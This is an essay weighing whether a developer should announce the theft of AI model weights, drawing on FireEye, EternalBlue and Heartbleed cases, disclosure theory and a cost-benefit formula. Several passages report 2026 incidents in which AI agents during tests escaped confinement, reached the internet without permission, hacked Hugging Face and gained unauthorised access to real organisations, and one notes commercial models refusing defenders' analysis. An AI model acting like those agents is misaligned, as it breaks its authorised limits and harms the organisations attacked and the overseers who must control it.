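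Most of what a clinic could do after a theft is therefore already advisable, but the theft could justify further measures that are too expensive in normal times. NCSC's *Actions to take when the cyber threat is heightened* (2022) describes security as a balance between the threat and the cost of defending against it, and says that a "temporary uplift in adversary capability" can justify a period of heightened alert. The *NCSC Cyber Vitals Checklist v1.0*, from Ireland's NCSC, also lists criminals becoming more capable as a reason to raise the alert. A stolen model that remained more capable than the free ones for several months would fit both descriptions.

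A town council might have an old planning website that nobody can update. Taking it offline for six months would cost $10,000 in extra staff time, and a break-in would cost $400,000. If the chance of a break-in during those months is 2 percent, taking the site offline prevents an average loss of $8,000, so the council should leave it running. If the model's theft raises the chance to 4 percent, the average loss prevented is $16,000, and the council should take the site down.

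| Defender | Already advisable | May become worthwhile after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Install updates promptly, use two-factor login, test backups | Disconnect old devices and records systems for some months |
| Town council | Phone suppliers on a known number before changing their bank details | Take websites that nobody can update offline, and have two people approve every large payment |
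| Volunteer software project | Use two-factor login, give researchers a private way to report flaws | Postpone new features to search for flaws, and keep the code of a fix private until the update is ready |
| Bank | Fix flaws faster, replace unsupported systems, limit staff access | Switch off risky services temporarily, and call customers back about more transfers |
| DNA synthesis firm | Compare orders with known pathogens, check who the customer is | Have experts review more orders, including short fragments, and delay orders from new customers |

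The right measures depend on what the stolen model can do. A DNA synthesis firm would have reason to screen its orders differently if the model could help with a biological weapon, but not if it were the flaw-finding model in the example. The checks on payments would matter most if the model could imitate voices or run convincing frauds.

Some defenders don't need a public announcement. Banks already have instructions from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, which issued a joint statement on advanced AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The authorities could contact the banks directly about a theft. DNA synthesis firms are also few enough to warn privately. Microsoft researchers warned them this way after finding that AI could redesign toxin genes so that the firms' screening software missed them. The researchers published their findings in 2025, after the companies had improved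 the software.

Clinics, councils and volunteer projects are too numerous to warn this way, so they have the most to gain from an announcement, but they are the least able to respond. Even for organisations in general, the British guidance says that widespread changes are unlikely to happen quickly when the threat changes.

The public and small defenders can't patch a flaw that only the thief's model has found. Installing existing patches still helps, because even the most sophisticated attackers use known flaws and stolen passwords when they can, as the NCSC notes.

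### FireEye's stolen tools

The American security company FireEye had hacking tools that its staff used, with permission, to test customers' defences. In late November 2020, FireEye noticed that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes, without the employee's knowledge. Kevin Mandia, the company's chief executive, told Congress that more than 100 staff then worked almost around the clock on the investigation (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). They concluded that a foreign intelligence service had broken in and taken some of the tools.

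FireEye (2020) announced the theft on 8 December. Like the developer in the example, it did not know whether the thief would use the tools or publish them. With the announcement, it published hundreds of countermeasures, many of them patterns that let security software recognise the tools. It also listed the software flaws that people should fix first, all of which were already public.

Others quickly shared and built on what FireEye published. In *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), the US cybersecurity agency CISA directed defenders to FireEye's countermeasures. Qualys' *Solorigate/Sunburst* (2020) reports that researcher Florian Roth ran FireEye's detection patterns against a large collection of suspicious files and put the results in a public spreadsheet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* told organisations to update vulnerable software and add two-factor login to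 remote access. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of FireEye, worked on adding any missing protections against the 16 listed flaws to its own products.

Palo Alto's work could protect a small defender that had never heard of FireEye. A clinic whose security product updates automatically benefits when the vendor responds to the announcement. Small defenders may get much of the benefit of a warning this way.

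In February 2021, Mandia said there was still no evidence that anyone had used the stolen tools. The announcement may have helped, since a tool that security software can recognise is less useful to a spy. But the thief may never have needed the tools, because FireEye did not expect them to add much to what such a capable attacker could already do.

FireEye later found that the intruders had got in through a tampered update to network software from SolarWinds. It told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public the next day. Dozens of organisations had been breached through the same update, and Mandia said they did not know until somebody told them. This second announcement probably did more good than the first, because victims learned from it how to find an intruder who was already inside.

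A developer whose model was stolen would find it harder than FireEye did to publish countermeasures. FireEye's tools were fixed programs, so its staff could describe what each one looked like. A stolen model can write new code for every attack, so no list of patterns would cover all of that code. But the developer still has its own copy of the model and could use it to look for the flaws the thief is likely to find.

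Mandia asked Congress for a confidential system in which government agencies and security companies could share warnings quickly, because companies that fear lawsuits and bad publicity hesitate to speak up. He wanted it to include technical help for small organisations without their own security expertise. He did not tell Congress that companies should always go public as FireEye had.

### The NSA's lost exploit

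The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly dealt with a more serious theft privately. For more than five years it used an exploit called EternalBlue to break into Windows computers. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online, and in January 2017 it listed others it held.

The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of EternalBlue's theft, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that the company credited nobody with finding the flaw, although it normally names people who report one. Microsoft gave a different account in April, when it told a journalist that no "individual or organization" had contacted it (emptywheel, 2017).

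The Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue on 14 April. Security researchers at first thought that no patch existed, because the exploit worked on their test computers. A well-known security account on Twitter, quoted in Fortune (2017), explained that the researchers had not installed the March updates because nothing indicated that the updates fixed these flaws. If people who test exploits for a living missed the patch's importance, an overworked hospital technician could easily have missed it too.

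On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit hundreds of thousands of machines in at least 150 countries, including some in British hospitals and Brazilian tax offices.

The private warning still did a lot of good. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, argues that it prevented "a true disaster", because patched computers were safe by the time the exploit was public. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, agreed in the *Post*'s report that the private process had worked, but he complained that no senior official had then shouted to the world, "This one is very serious and we need to protect ourselves."

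WannaCry caused far more damage than FireEye's stolen tools, but this doesn't prove that publicity works better than a private warning. EternalBlue was much more dangerous, and the Shadow Brokers published it, whereas nobody is known to have published FireEye's tools. The useful difference is that FireEye told defenders what to do and why it was urgent, while Windows users received the patch without learning why it was urgent.

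### What a louder warning might have changed

Windows users had 59 days between the patch on 14 March and WannaCry. If the NSA had warned the public before the patch, it would have directed attackers to a flaw that nobody could fix. An explanation after the patch would have given away much less, because skilled attackers could already find the flaw by studying the patch. The best time to explain the danger was therefore probably the day the patch came out.

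Most of the victims could have used the patch. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, found that about 98 percent of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) reports that Microsoft had built a fix for the much older Windows XP in February but did not release it to everyone until the attack had started. A louder warning might have led Microsoft to release the XP fix sooner, though few of the known victims would have needed it.

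English hospitals' experience suggests that an urgent warning would not have been enough. The UK's National Audit Office later found that NHS Digital, which ran the health service's technology, had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April. The health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

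The WannaCry outbreak drew more attention to the danger than any official warning could have. Yet in late June another destructive program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue to infect computers that were still unpatched, though it had other ways to spread.

Two years later, Microsoft and the NSA did what McNerney had wanted. In May 2019 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw known as BlueKeep and warned publicly that attackers could use it for another attack like WannaCry. This time the patch covered Windows XP from the start. The NSA issued its own public warning in June. The security company Bitsight counted 972,829 vulnerable computers on the internet on 31 May and 805,665 on 2 July, a fall of 17 percent.

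That is a disappointing response to such a clear warning, though the count started more than two weeks after the patch, by which time the most careful users had presumably installed it. No outbreak like WannaCry followed. There is no way to know how many people would have patched if Microsoft had said nothing.

The NSA seems to have learned from the episode. Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw* describes how the agency reported another serious Windows flaw in 2020 and arranged a phone briefing about it. By then the US government had revised its policy to put more emphasis on disclosing flaws.

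### How quickly people patch after a warning

Better measurements exist for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became front-page news in April 2014. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet to see who had fixed it. The hundred most popular websites were safe within about two days. Among the million most popular, 11 percent of the sites that used encryption were still vulnerable after two days, and about 3 percent after two months.

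About three weeks after the news broke, the researchers ran an experiment in which they emailed the people responsible for some of the machines that were still vulnerable and left the rest for later. Over the next eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group fixed the problem, compared with 26.8 percent of the second. Even after a heavily publicised warning, many people still needed to be told that their own machine was affected.

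CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on the list and 621 days to fix one that was not. The list probably explains only part of this difference, since flaws that attackers are using tend to be serious and to get more attention anyway. American federal agencies also have to fix listed flaws by a deadline, a requirement most small defenders don't face.

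None of this research measures small organisations separately, but less popular websites took longest to fix Heartbleed, and many of them presumably belonged to small organisations. If so, an announcement helps small organisations less than large ones, unless someone also messages the small ones directly or a supplier installs the fix for them.

All of these warnings also concerned a flaw that people could fix. After a theft announcement, people would usually have to prepare for attacks on flaws that nobody has identified yet, and fewer may respond. But a faster response would matter more than it did in 2014, because an AI model can turn a new patch into a working exploit before most users have installed it.

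### The July 2026 disclosures

A disclosure can also help people by prompting other companies to look for the same problem. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company didn't know which model was responsible and asked users to replace their access keys as a precaution. Commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the disclosure also advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

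According to a Reuters timeline that Saunders summarises in *AIPolitics 25*, OpenAI staff found clues in their own records that weekend, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The company said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand the incident and judge what models could now do.

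In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch suspects that OpenAI felt forced to speak because Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. If both are right, Hugging Face's announcement affected what everyone else learned more than what OpenAI knew.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It started on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so they could start repairs only because OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to check.

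Other people responded almost as quickly. By 27 July, hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and anyone running AI agents could read it. Two pairs of members of Congress introduced bills on 23 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report "for everyone" after its review.

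Arnold and Llerena use this response as an argument for publicity. They say many of the best questions about the incident came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. For example, outsiders asked how well OpenAI had confined the models and how long it took to notice their escape. Arnold and Llerena expect the investigation to go "substantially better" because these discussions happened in public.

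Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, supports disclosure, arguing that AI is changing too fast for developers or regulators to anticipate every risk. He told Buie-Moltz that policy should aim to maximise "rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". He worries that companies will hide problems if reporting one automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where a company may know about a defect that its customers can't see. A developer can't take back a stolen model, so warning people is the only part of a recall it can carry out.

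These are good arguments for disclosing a theft of model weights to someone, but weaker arguments for announcing it publicly. Laseter was talking about AI incidents in general, and confidential reports to government and other developers could achieve much of what he wants. The July incident also left no stolen copy for criminals to look for, so publicizing it was less risky than publicizing a theft would be.

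A private message from OpenAI could also have prompted Anthropic's review, but OpenAI would have had to guess which companies had the same problem. A public statement reaches companies that OpenAI would not have thought to contact.

### Alarm, fatigue and missing instructions

Sociologists who study disasters, starting with Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s, have found that people rarely panic and are more likely to ignore a warning than to overreact to it. The patching figures are consistent with this. Officials sometimes keep quiet about a danger because they fear panic. After a theft announcement, a few people might waste money on useless security products or fall for a fake update, but most clinics would probably do too little.

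Warning fatigue is a more serious problem. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. A true theft announcement can still feel like a false alarm, because the thief may never attack anyone, or may do it so quietly that nobody connects the attack with the stolen model.

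Long alerts also wear out the people who have to respond. *NCSC issues new guidance on long-term cyber resilience*, which describes British advice given during the war in Ukraine, warns that a prolonged heavy workload can make security staff less productive and more likely to make mistakes. A clinic may have only one security employee. Because free models will eventually catch up with the stolen one, the developer could say roughly how long the extra precautions are likely to be worthwhile.

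The remaining objection is that a warning is useless if it doesn't tell people what to do. Howard Leventhal and colleagues tested something similar at Yale University in 1965 by giving students frightening information about tetanus and urging them to get vaccinated. Only about 3 percent did. When students also received a map to the health centre and were asked to plan when they would go, 28 percent got vaccinated. Another group received the map and the request to plan but no frightening information, and none of them went.

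The groups had only about 30 students each, but the results fit the two thefts well. Windows users in March 2017 were like the students who got only the map, because they had a patch but no reason to hurry. An announcement that said only that a dangerous model was missing would have the opposite problem, giving people a reason to hurry without telling them what to do.

A developer can give useful instructions without knowing where the thief will strike. In 2022 the British authorities warned organisations about cyberattacks linked to Ukraine, although they knew of no specific threat to those organisations. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Actions to take when the cyber threat is heightened* passed on a short list of steps, such as installing patches and checking that backups could be restored, both of which a clinic with one technician could do in a weekend.

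## Whether silence would keep the theft secret

A developer that says nothing can't be sure that criminals won't hear about the theft, though the argument against announcing assumes they won't. The thief knows, and so do some of the developer's staff and perhaps some officials. If one of them is likely to reveal the theft, the developer can only influence when people find out and from whom.

### How a theft comes out

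A thief who wants to sell a stolen model has to tell possible buyers about it. A thief who wants attention may post the files, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools. An extortionist has a reason to keep quiet while the developer might still pay, but may go public if the developer refuses. In 2016 Uber paid two hackers $100,000 to delete data about 57 million people and say nothing. That secret lasted about a year, until a new chief executive disclosed it.

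Staff may also talk. More than 100 people worked on FireEye's investigation, and any of them could have told a friend or a reporter. Managers may not know how much their employees know. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed in late May that an AI agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board.

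Journalists usually depend on such insiders, as Bloomberg did when it revealed the unauthorised access to Mythos two weeks after the access began. A developer can also expose a theft by suing. In July 2026, Apple accused former employees now at OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, in a lawsuit that The Information covered.

Somebody might notice the stolen model's activity, but identifying the model would be hard. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI linked the attack to one of its models on 20 July, a day after its monitoring raised an alert. A developer would have no monitoring records of a stolen copy running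 on the thief's machines.

If the thief sold access, customers might recognise the model from its style or from abilities that no public model had.

### The chance of exposure over time

Suppose that a secret theft has the same chance, *p*, of becoming public each week. The chance that it has come out after *n* weeks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the theft has a 2 percent chance of becoming public each week, the chance that it becomes public within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41 percent. With a 10 percent weekly chance, the 26-week chance is about 94 percent.

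| Weeks of silence | Chance of exposure at 2% a week | Chance of exposure at 10% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 13 | 23% | 75% |
| 26 | 41% | 94% |
| 52 | 65% | More than 99% |

The number of people who know could explain the difference between the columns. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the theft in any week, the weekly chance of exposure is about 2 percent with 20 people and nearly 10 percent with 100. A developer that confidentially warned 80 outsiders could therefore move from the middle column almost to the last one, unless those outsiders were unusually discreet.

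An earlier break-in at OpenAI suggests that a secret can last even when many people know it. In early 2023 an intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, but not its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public, and the *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024, about 60 weeks later. If a secret has a 10 percent chance of exposure each week, its chance of lasting 60 weeks is below 1 in 500. With a 2 percent weekly chance, it is about 30 percent. The lower rate fits this case much better, but journalists and criminals would probably take more interest in a stolen dangerous model.

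The weekly chance would also change over time. It might be close to zero while the thief did nothing, then jump when the thief offered the model for sale or attacked somebody.

### Who learns first

If the theft has a 2 percent chance of becoming public each week, it would stay secret for an average of about 20 of the next 26 weeks. If the chance is 10 percent, the average falls to about nine. An announcement today can therefore give criminals and defenders only that many extra weeks of knowing about the theft.

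Suppose announcing the theft would cause $10 million of harm and prevent $15 million, spread evenly over 26 weeks, if the theft would otherwise stay secret. If the theft instead has a 2 percent chance of being exposed anyway each week, the announcement is responsible for 79 percent of each amount, and its net benefit falls from $5 million to about $3.9 million. With a 10 percent weekly chance, it is responsible for 36 percent, and the net benefit is $1.8 million. If the two amounts were swapped, the net harm would shrink in the same way, so likely exposure makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better.

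That holds only if criminals and defenders would learn of the theft at the same time. If the thief advertises the model on a criminal forum, criminals may hear two months before clinics do. During those months, criminals can look for a copy while clinics have no reason to take extra precautions. Announcing the theft when the advertisement appeared would tell many of those criminals little new, but it would warn clinics two months earlier.

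If people learn of the theft because somebody recognises the model in an attack, the first victims get no warning. A newspaper story reaches everyone at once, but it may name the seller and is unlikely to include instructions a clinic could follow. The developer may not be the first to know that something is wrong. Hugging Face had already reported an attack to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*.

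### The allure of a secret

Concealment can also make the information more attractive to anyone who discovers that it is being hidden. Bostrom argues that an adversary who finds his enemy trying hard to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. "Secrets have a special allure," he writes. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

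Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house in California. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) says that few people would have known about the photograph if she had not drawn attention to it. *Exploring the Streisand effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why suppression attracts attention: conflict is interesting, people take the suppression as a sign that the information is valuable, and they may be offended enough to seek it out. Criminals would care mostly about the value of a stolen model, while journalists might be drawn by the conflict or the offence.

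The encyclopedia article *Streisand effect* cites a study in which the circulation of banned books in the United States rose by 12 percent on average relative to other books. It also reports that after Twitter blocked a *New York Post* story in 2020, shares of it rose from 5,500 to about 10,000 every 15 minutes, though some of that increase might have happened anyway.

*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) mentions a case involving official secrets, in which France's intelligence agency allegedly asked for the removal of part of an online encyclopedia article, and the article then became the site's most-viewed page. But people remember such cases because the suppression failed. Hardly anyone hears about suppression that works, so famous failures can't show how often it backfires.

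Hobbs and Roberts's own study is more informative because it follows a large group of people through a single act of censorship. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. The researchers sampled areas of mainland China in proportion to their population and collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with locations there. Anyone who posted from the mainland after the block had to use a tool such as a VPN, which routes an internet connection through another country.

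The average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell 47 percent, from 6,368 to 3,376. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in one day, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. Lantern also reports that new Twitter accounts from mainland China increased by more than 600 percent, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes an online forum where users at one point posted several new VPN tutorials every minute.

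Instagram use nearly halved after the block, and Hobbs and Roberts say explicitly that they did not find a Streisand effect, in which the block would have made Instagram more attractive. People who evaded the block did so because they were used to Instagram, and the same tools let them read political pages that China had blocked for years. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect.

The gateway effect does not fit the theft of an unreleased model well, since outsiders are not already using the model. The effect could matter if a developer withdrew a popular model from sale after a theft. Some former customers might then look for the stolen copy and come across other criminal tools in the same places.

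The study better supports taking down links to the stolen files, since almost half of Instagram's users stopped posting when access became harder. Hobbs and Roberts also cite evidence that even small obstacles greatly reduce how much information people seek, especially when they don't notice the censorship. Saying nothing about a theft is therefore less likely to backfire than threatening a journalist who has found out. Neither would help much once the stolen model was causing visible damage. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that a crisis can itself lead people to get around censorship.

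### What people infer from silence

A developer's silence can reassure people only if they expect developers to announce thefts. Suppose thieves have stolen weights from 100 of 1,000 developers, and all 100 victims know it. If every victim announces the theft, people can tell that the other 900 developers were not robbed. If half do, 50 of the 950 silent developers, or about 5 percent, are victims. If none do, each silent developer's chance of being a victim remains 10 percent.

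Denials similarly become less informative as more victims lie. Suppose reporters ask all 1,000 developers, and the 900 that have had nothing stolen truthfully deny a theft. About 1 percent of the denials are false if 10 of the 100 victims lie, and about 9 percent are false if 90 do. Since 10 percent of all the developers are victims, a denial in the second case is hardly any reassurance. The state laws against misleading statements about catastrophic risk may make some denials more credible.

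Refusing to comment can also reveal something if a company does it only when it has something to hide. The CIA deals with this by routinely refusing to confirm or deny certain matters. A developer could do the same, but it would have to refuse to comment even when nobody had stolen anything, so it could not reassure its customers.

After the July incident, OpenAI faced questions from people who could not tell what its silence meant. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more information, and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a detailed transcript. Forlini lists no questions about whether a copy of the model's weights had left OpenAI's servers.

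The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* asked this question. Its author thought such an escape unlikely, but wanted OpenAI to show that the AI was not running on somebody else's computer. The author also wanted the public to demand the same after every such incident, and believed nobody else had made this demand.

OpenAI said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In August it said it had quarantined the weights. It did not say in either statement whether any copy had left the company, and securing one copy can't show that no others exist.

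An outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also left the question open. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but not the next six days, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of research machines.

This is not evidence that weights left the company. OpenAI published many embarrassing details about the incident, so a reader who trusts the company might expect it to have disclosed a loss of weights too. A reader who thinks developers hide thefts would find the omission less reassuring.

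Network traffic records could provide better evidence. They should show several terabytes of files leaving, although an intruder with administrator access might be able to alter some of the records. The blog post calls for AI companies to provide enough evidence to convince independent experts that no escaped copy is still running.

### Thefts that stay secret

Some thefts stay secret for years. Yahoo's security staff learned in late 2014 that intruders had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016. In Bilge and Dumitras's study, attackers used secret software flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. These cases may understate how long secrecy can last, because they exclude secrets that never came out.

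A state that stole a model for its own research would have little reason to boast about the theft or sell the model. If few people at the developer knew about the theft, the weekly chance of exposure could be well below 2 percent. An announcement might then inform thousands of criminals who would otherwise never have heard of it, although they would be unlikely to get a copy from the state.

The thief may not know what the model can do, for example if they copied everything on a server and the weights were stored under a code name. In December 2013 thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying radioactive cobalt-60 from a hospital, apparently without knowing what was inside. The authorities warned the public, and searchers found the cobalt two days after the theft. Such a warning gives thieves an urgent reason to abandon radioactive cargo, but revealing that a stolen file contains a powerful AI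 model gives the thief a reason to keep it. The risk of tipping off the thief is smaller if they went to great trouble to reach that particular file.

Silence can also keep the thief from learning that the developer has noticed. While the thief is still careless, investigators may be able to trace its servers or pose as buyers. But the developer can't safely leave the stolen passwords working for long, and when they stop working, the thief may realize that the theft has been noticed.

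The United States kept a similar secret about Venona, a project begun in 1943 to decode Soviet intelligence messages. The messages it decoded after the war helped expose Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The government did not reveal the project until 1995, but Soviet intelligence had learned of it from its own agents by about 1949. For most of that time, the American public knew less about the project than the Soviet Union did.

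## When an announcement does more good than harm

According to premise 4, the harm from announcing a theft exceeds the benefit of warning the public and small defenders. Nobody has tested this for stolen AI models, but researchers have worked out when disclosing other dangers, mostly software flaws, does more good than harm. Their theories suggest which quantities a developer would have to estimate.

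### Who can use the information

Whether a disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004). This is how programmers who say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that hiding how a system works does not protect it, and soldiers who accept the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" can both be right.

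| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Clinics, town councils and volunteer software projects meet all three conditions. An army, by contrast, has little reason to publish the location of its land mines, because it knows who its soldiers are, can tell them privately and can order them to keep away.

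Swire also argues that secrecy works badly when attackers can easily try again and again. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and learn something from each attempt, so the owner can't hide its weaknesses for long. But probing a firewall does not reveal that somebody has stolen an AI model. A theft may therefore be easier to keep secret than a flaw in a program that anyone can buy and examine.

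A theft announcement best fits the information-sharing category of Swire's model, because it could help both attackers and defenders a lot. The model doesn't determine whether to disclose in such cases, so a developer has to estimate which side would gain more.

### How long to wait before publishing

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise between publishing a software flaw immediately and staying silent forever. The finder tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after allowing time for a fix.

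Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled how long a public body should keep a software flaw secret. In their model, the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The maker bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it usually releases the patch later than would be best for everyone. The public body can make the maker act sooner by shortening the period of secrecy.

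For example, releasing a patch one week sooner might cost the maker $300,000 and save its customers $1 million. If the maker bears 20 percent of its customers' losses, for instance through lost sales, it gains only $200,000 by hurrying, so it waits. A publication deadline can change this decision, because attacks increase after publication and each week of delay then costs the maker more.

The disclosure model also covers customers who can protect themselves before the patch arrives, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature. Their ability to do this favours earlier publication, but it can sometimes increase the total harm, because earlier publication exposes customers who can't protect themselves to more attackers. The same could happen after a theft announcement if banks switched off risky services within days and clinics did not.

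In this model, early publication is worthwhile if it hurries somebody who can fix the problem. Nobody can fix a stolen copy of an AI model, but the developer can close the route the thief used, and software makers can patch the flaws that the developer finds using its own copy. A deadline could speed up both.

### Where the software comparison fails

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying conclusions about software flaws to AI. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also drew on computer security,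 criticising OpenAI's delay of several months because people often publish software flaws after about a month.

That comparison assumes defenders can use the time to fix the problem. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

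Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be even harder to change than locks. For example, criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" sets out several questions to ask about any disclosure. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, and could they use it? Do defenders already know about the danger? Is there a good defence, and how easily would it spread? The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. After a theft announcement, this zone might contain well-organised criminal gangs, which could run a stolen model but would not otherwise know that one was for sale. Most beginners would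 fall outside the zone because they couldn't run the model, and a major state might fall outside it because it could build its own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion applies only partly to announcing the theft of a model. Published research may include code or weights, whereas a theft announcement gives criminals no tool. The model in the running example also attacks software, and they consider digital systems the easiest kind to patch at scale. Their conclusion applies more to a stolen model that imitates voices or helps with biological weapons than to one that finds software flaws.

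### A formula for the comparison

The benefit of an announcement is the expected harm that it prevents:

benefit = *p* × *L* × *s* × *r*

- *p* is the chance that the thief, or somebody the thief supplies, attacks within a year.
- *L* is the loss from such attacks if nobody takes extra precautions.
- *s* is the share of defenders who act because of the announcement.
- *r* is the share of their losses that those defenders avoid by acting.

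The cost is the expected harm that the announcement adds:

cost = *n* × *h* + *q* × *D*

- *n* is the expected number of extra criminal or terrorist groups that obtain a working copy because of the announcement.
- *h* is the average harm that each of them does with it, beyond what a free model would allow.
- *q* is the increase in the chance that somebody else breaks into the developer and steals a model.
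- *D* is the average harm from that second theft.

The developer should announce the theft if the announcement would do more good than harm. If the theft would probably become public anyway, announcing it does less good and less harm, as the earlier exposure calculation showed, but whichever was larger usually stays larger.

The formula treats all defenders as having the same amount to lose. If the defenders who act are mostly those with the most at stake, *s* should be higher than a simple count would give. The formula also leaves out the cost of precautions and the ordinary attacks they prevent. In the earlier example, precautions cost the clinics $600,000 and prevented $3 million in losses from ordinary attacks. Including both figures would favour an announcement, though a general warning could also prevent many of those attacks.

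### Three thefts compared

The result depends heavily on who has the model and whether others can get it. The numbers below are illustrative, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Input | State steals an advertised model | Criminals steal a secret model and the route is open | Files already online |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of attack | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 |
| *L*, loss | 2,000 | 500 | 240 |
| *s*, share who act | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
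| *r*, reduction in loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Benefit** | **1.00** | **3.75** | **12.00** |
| *n*, extra holders | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| *h*, harm per holder | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *q*, extra chance of a second theft | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| *D*, harm from a second theft | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Cost** | **0.23** | **9.50** | **5.25** |
| **Benefit minus cost** | **+0.77** | **−5.75** | **+6.75** |

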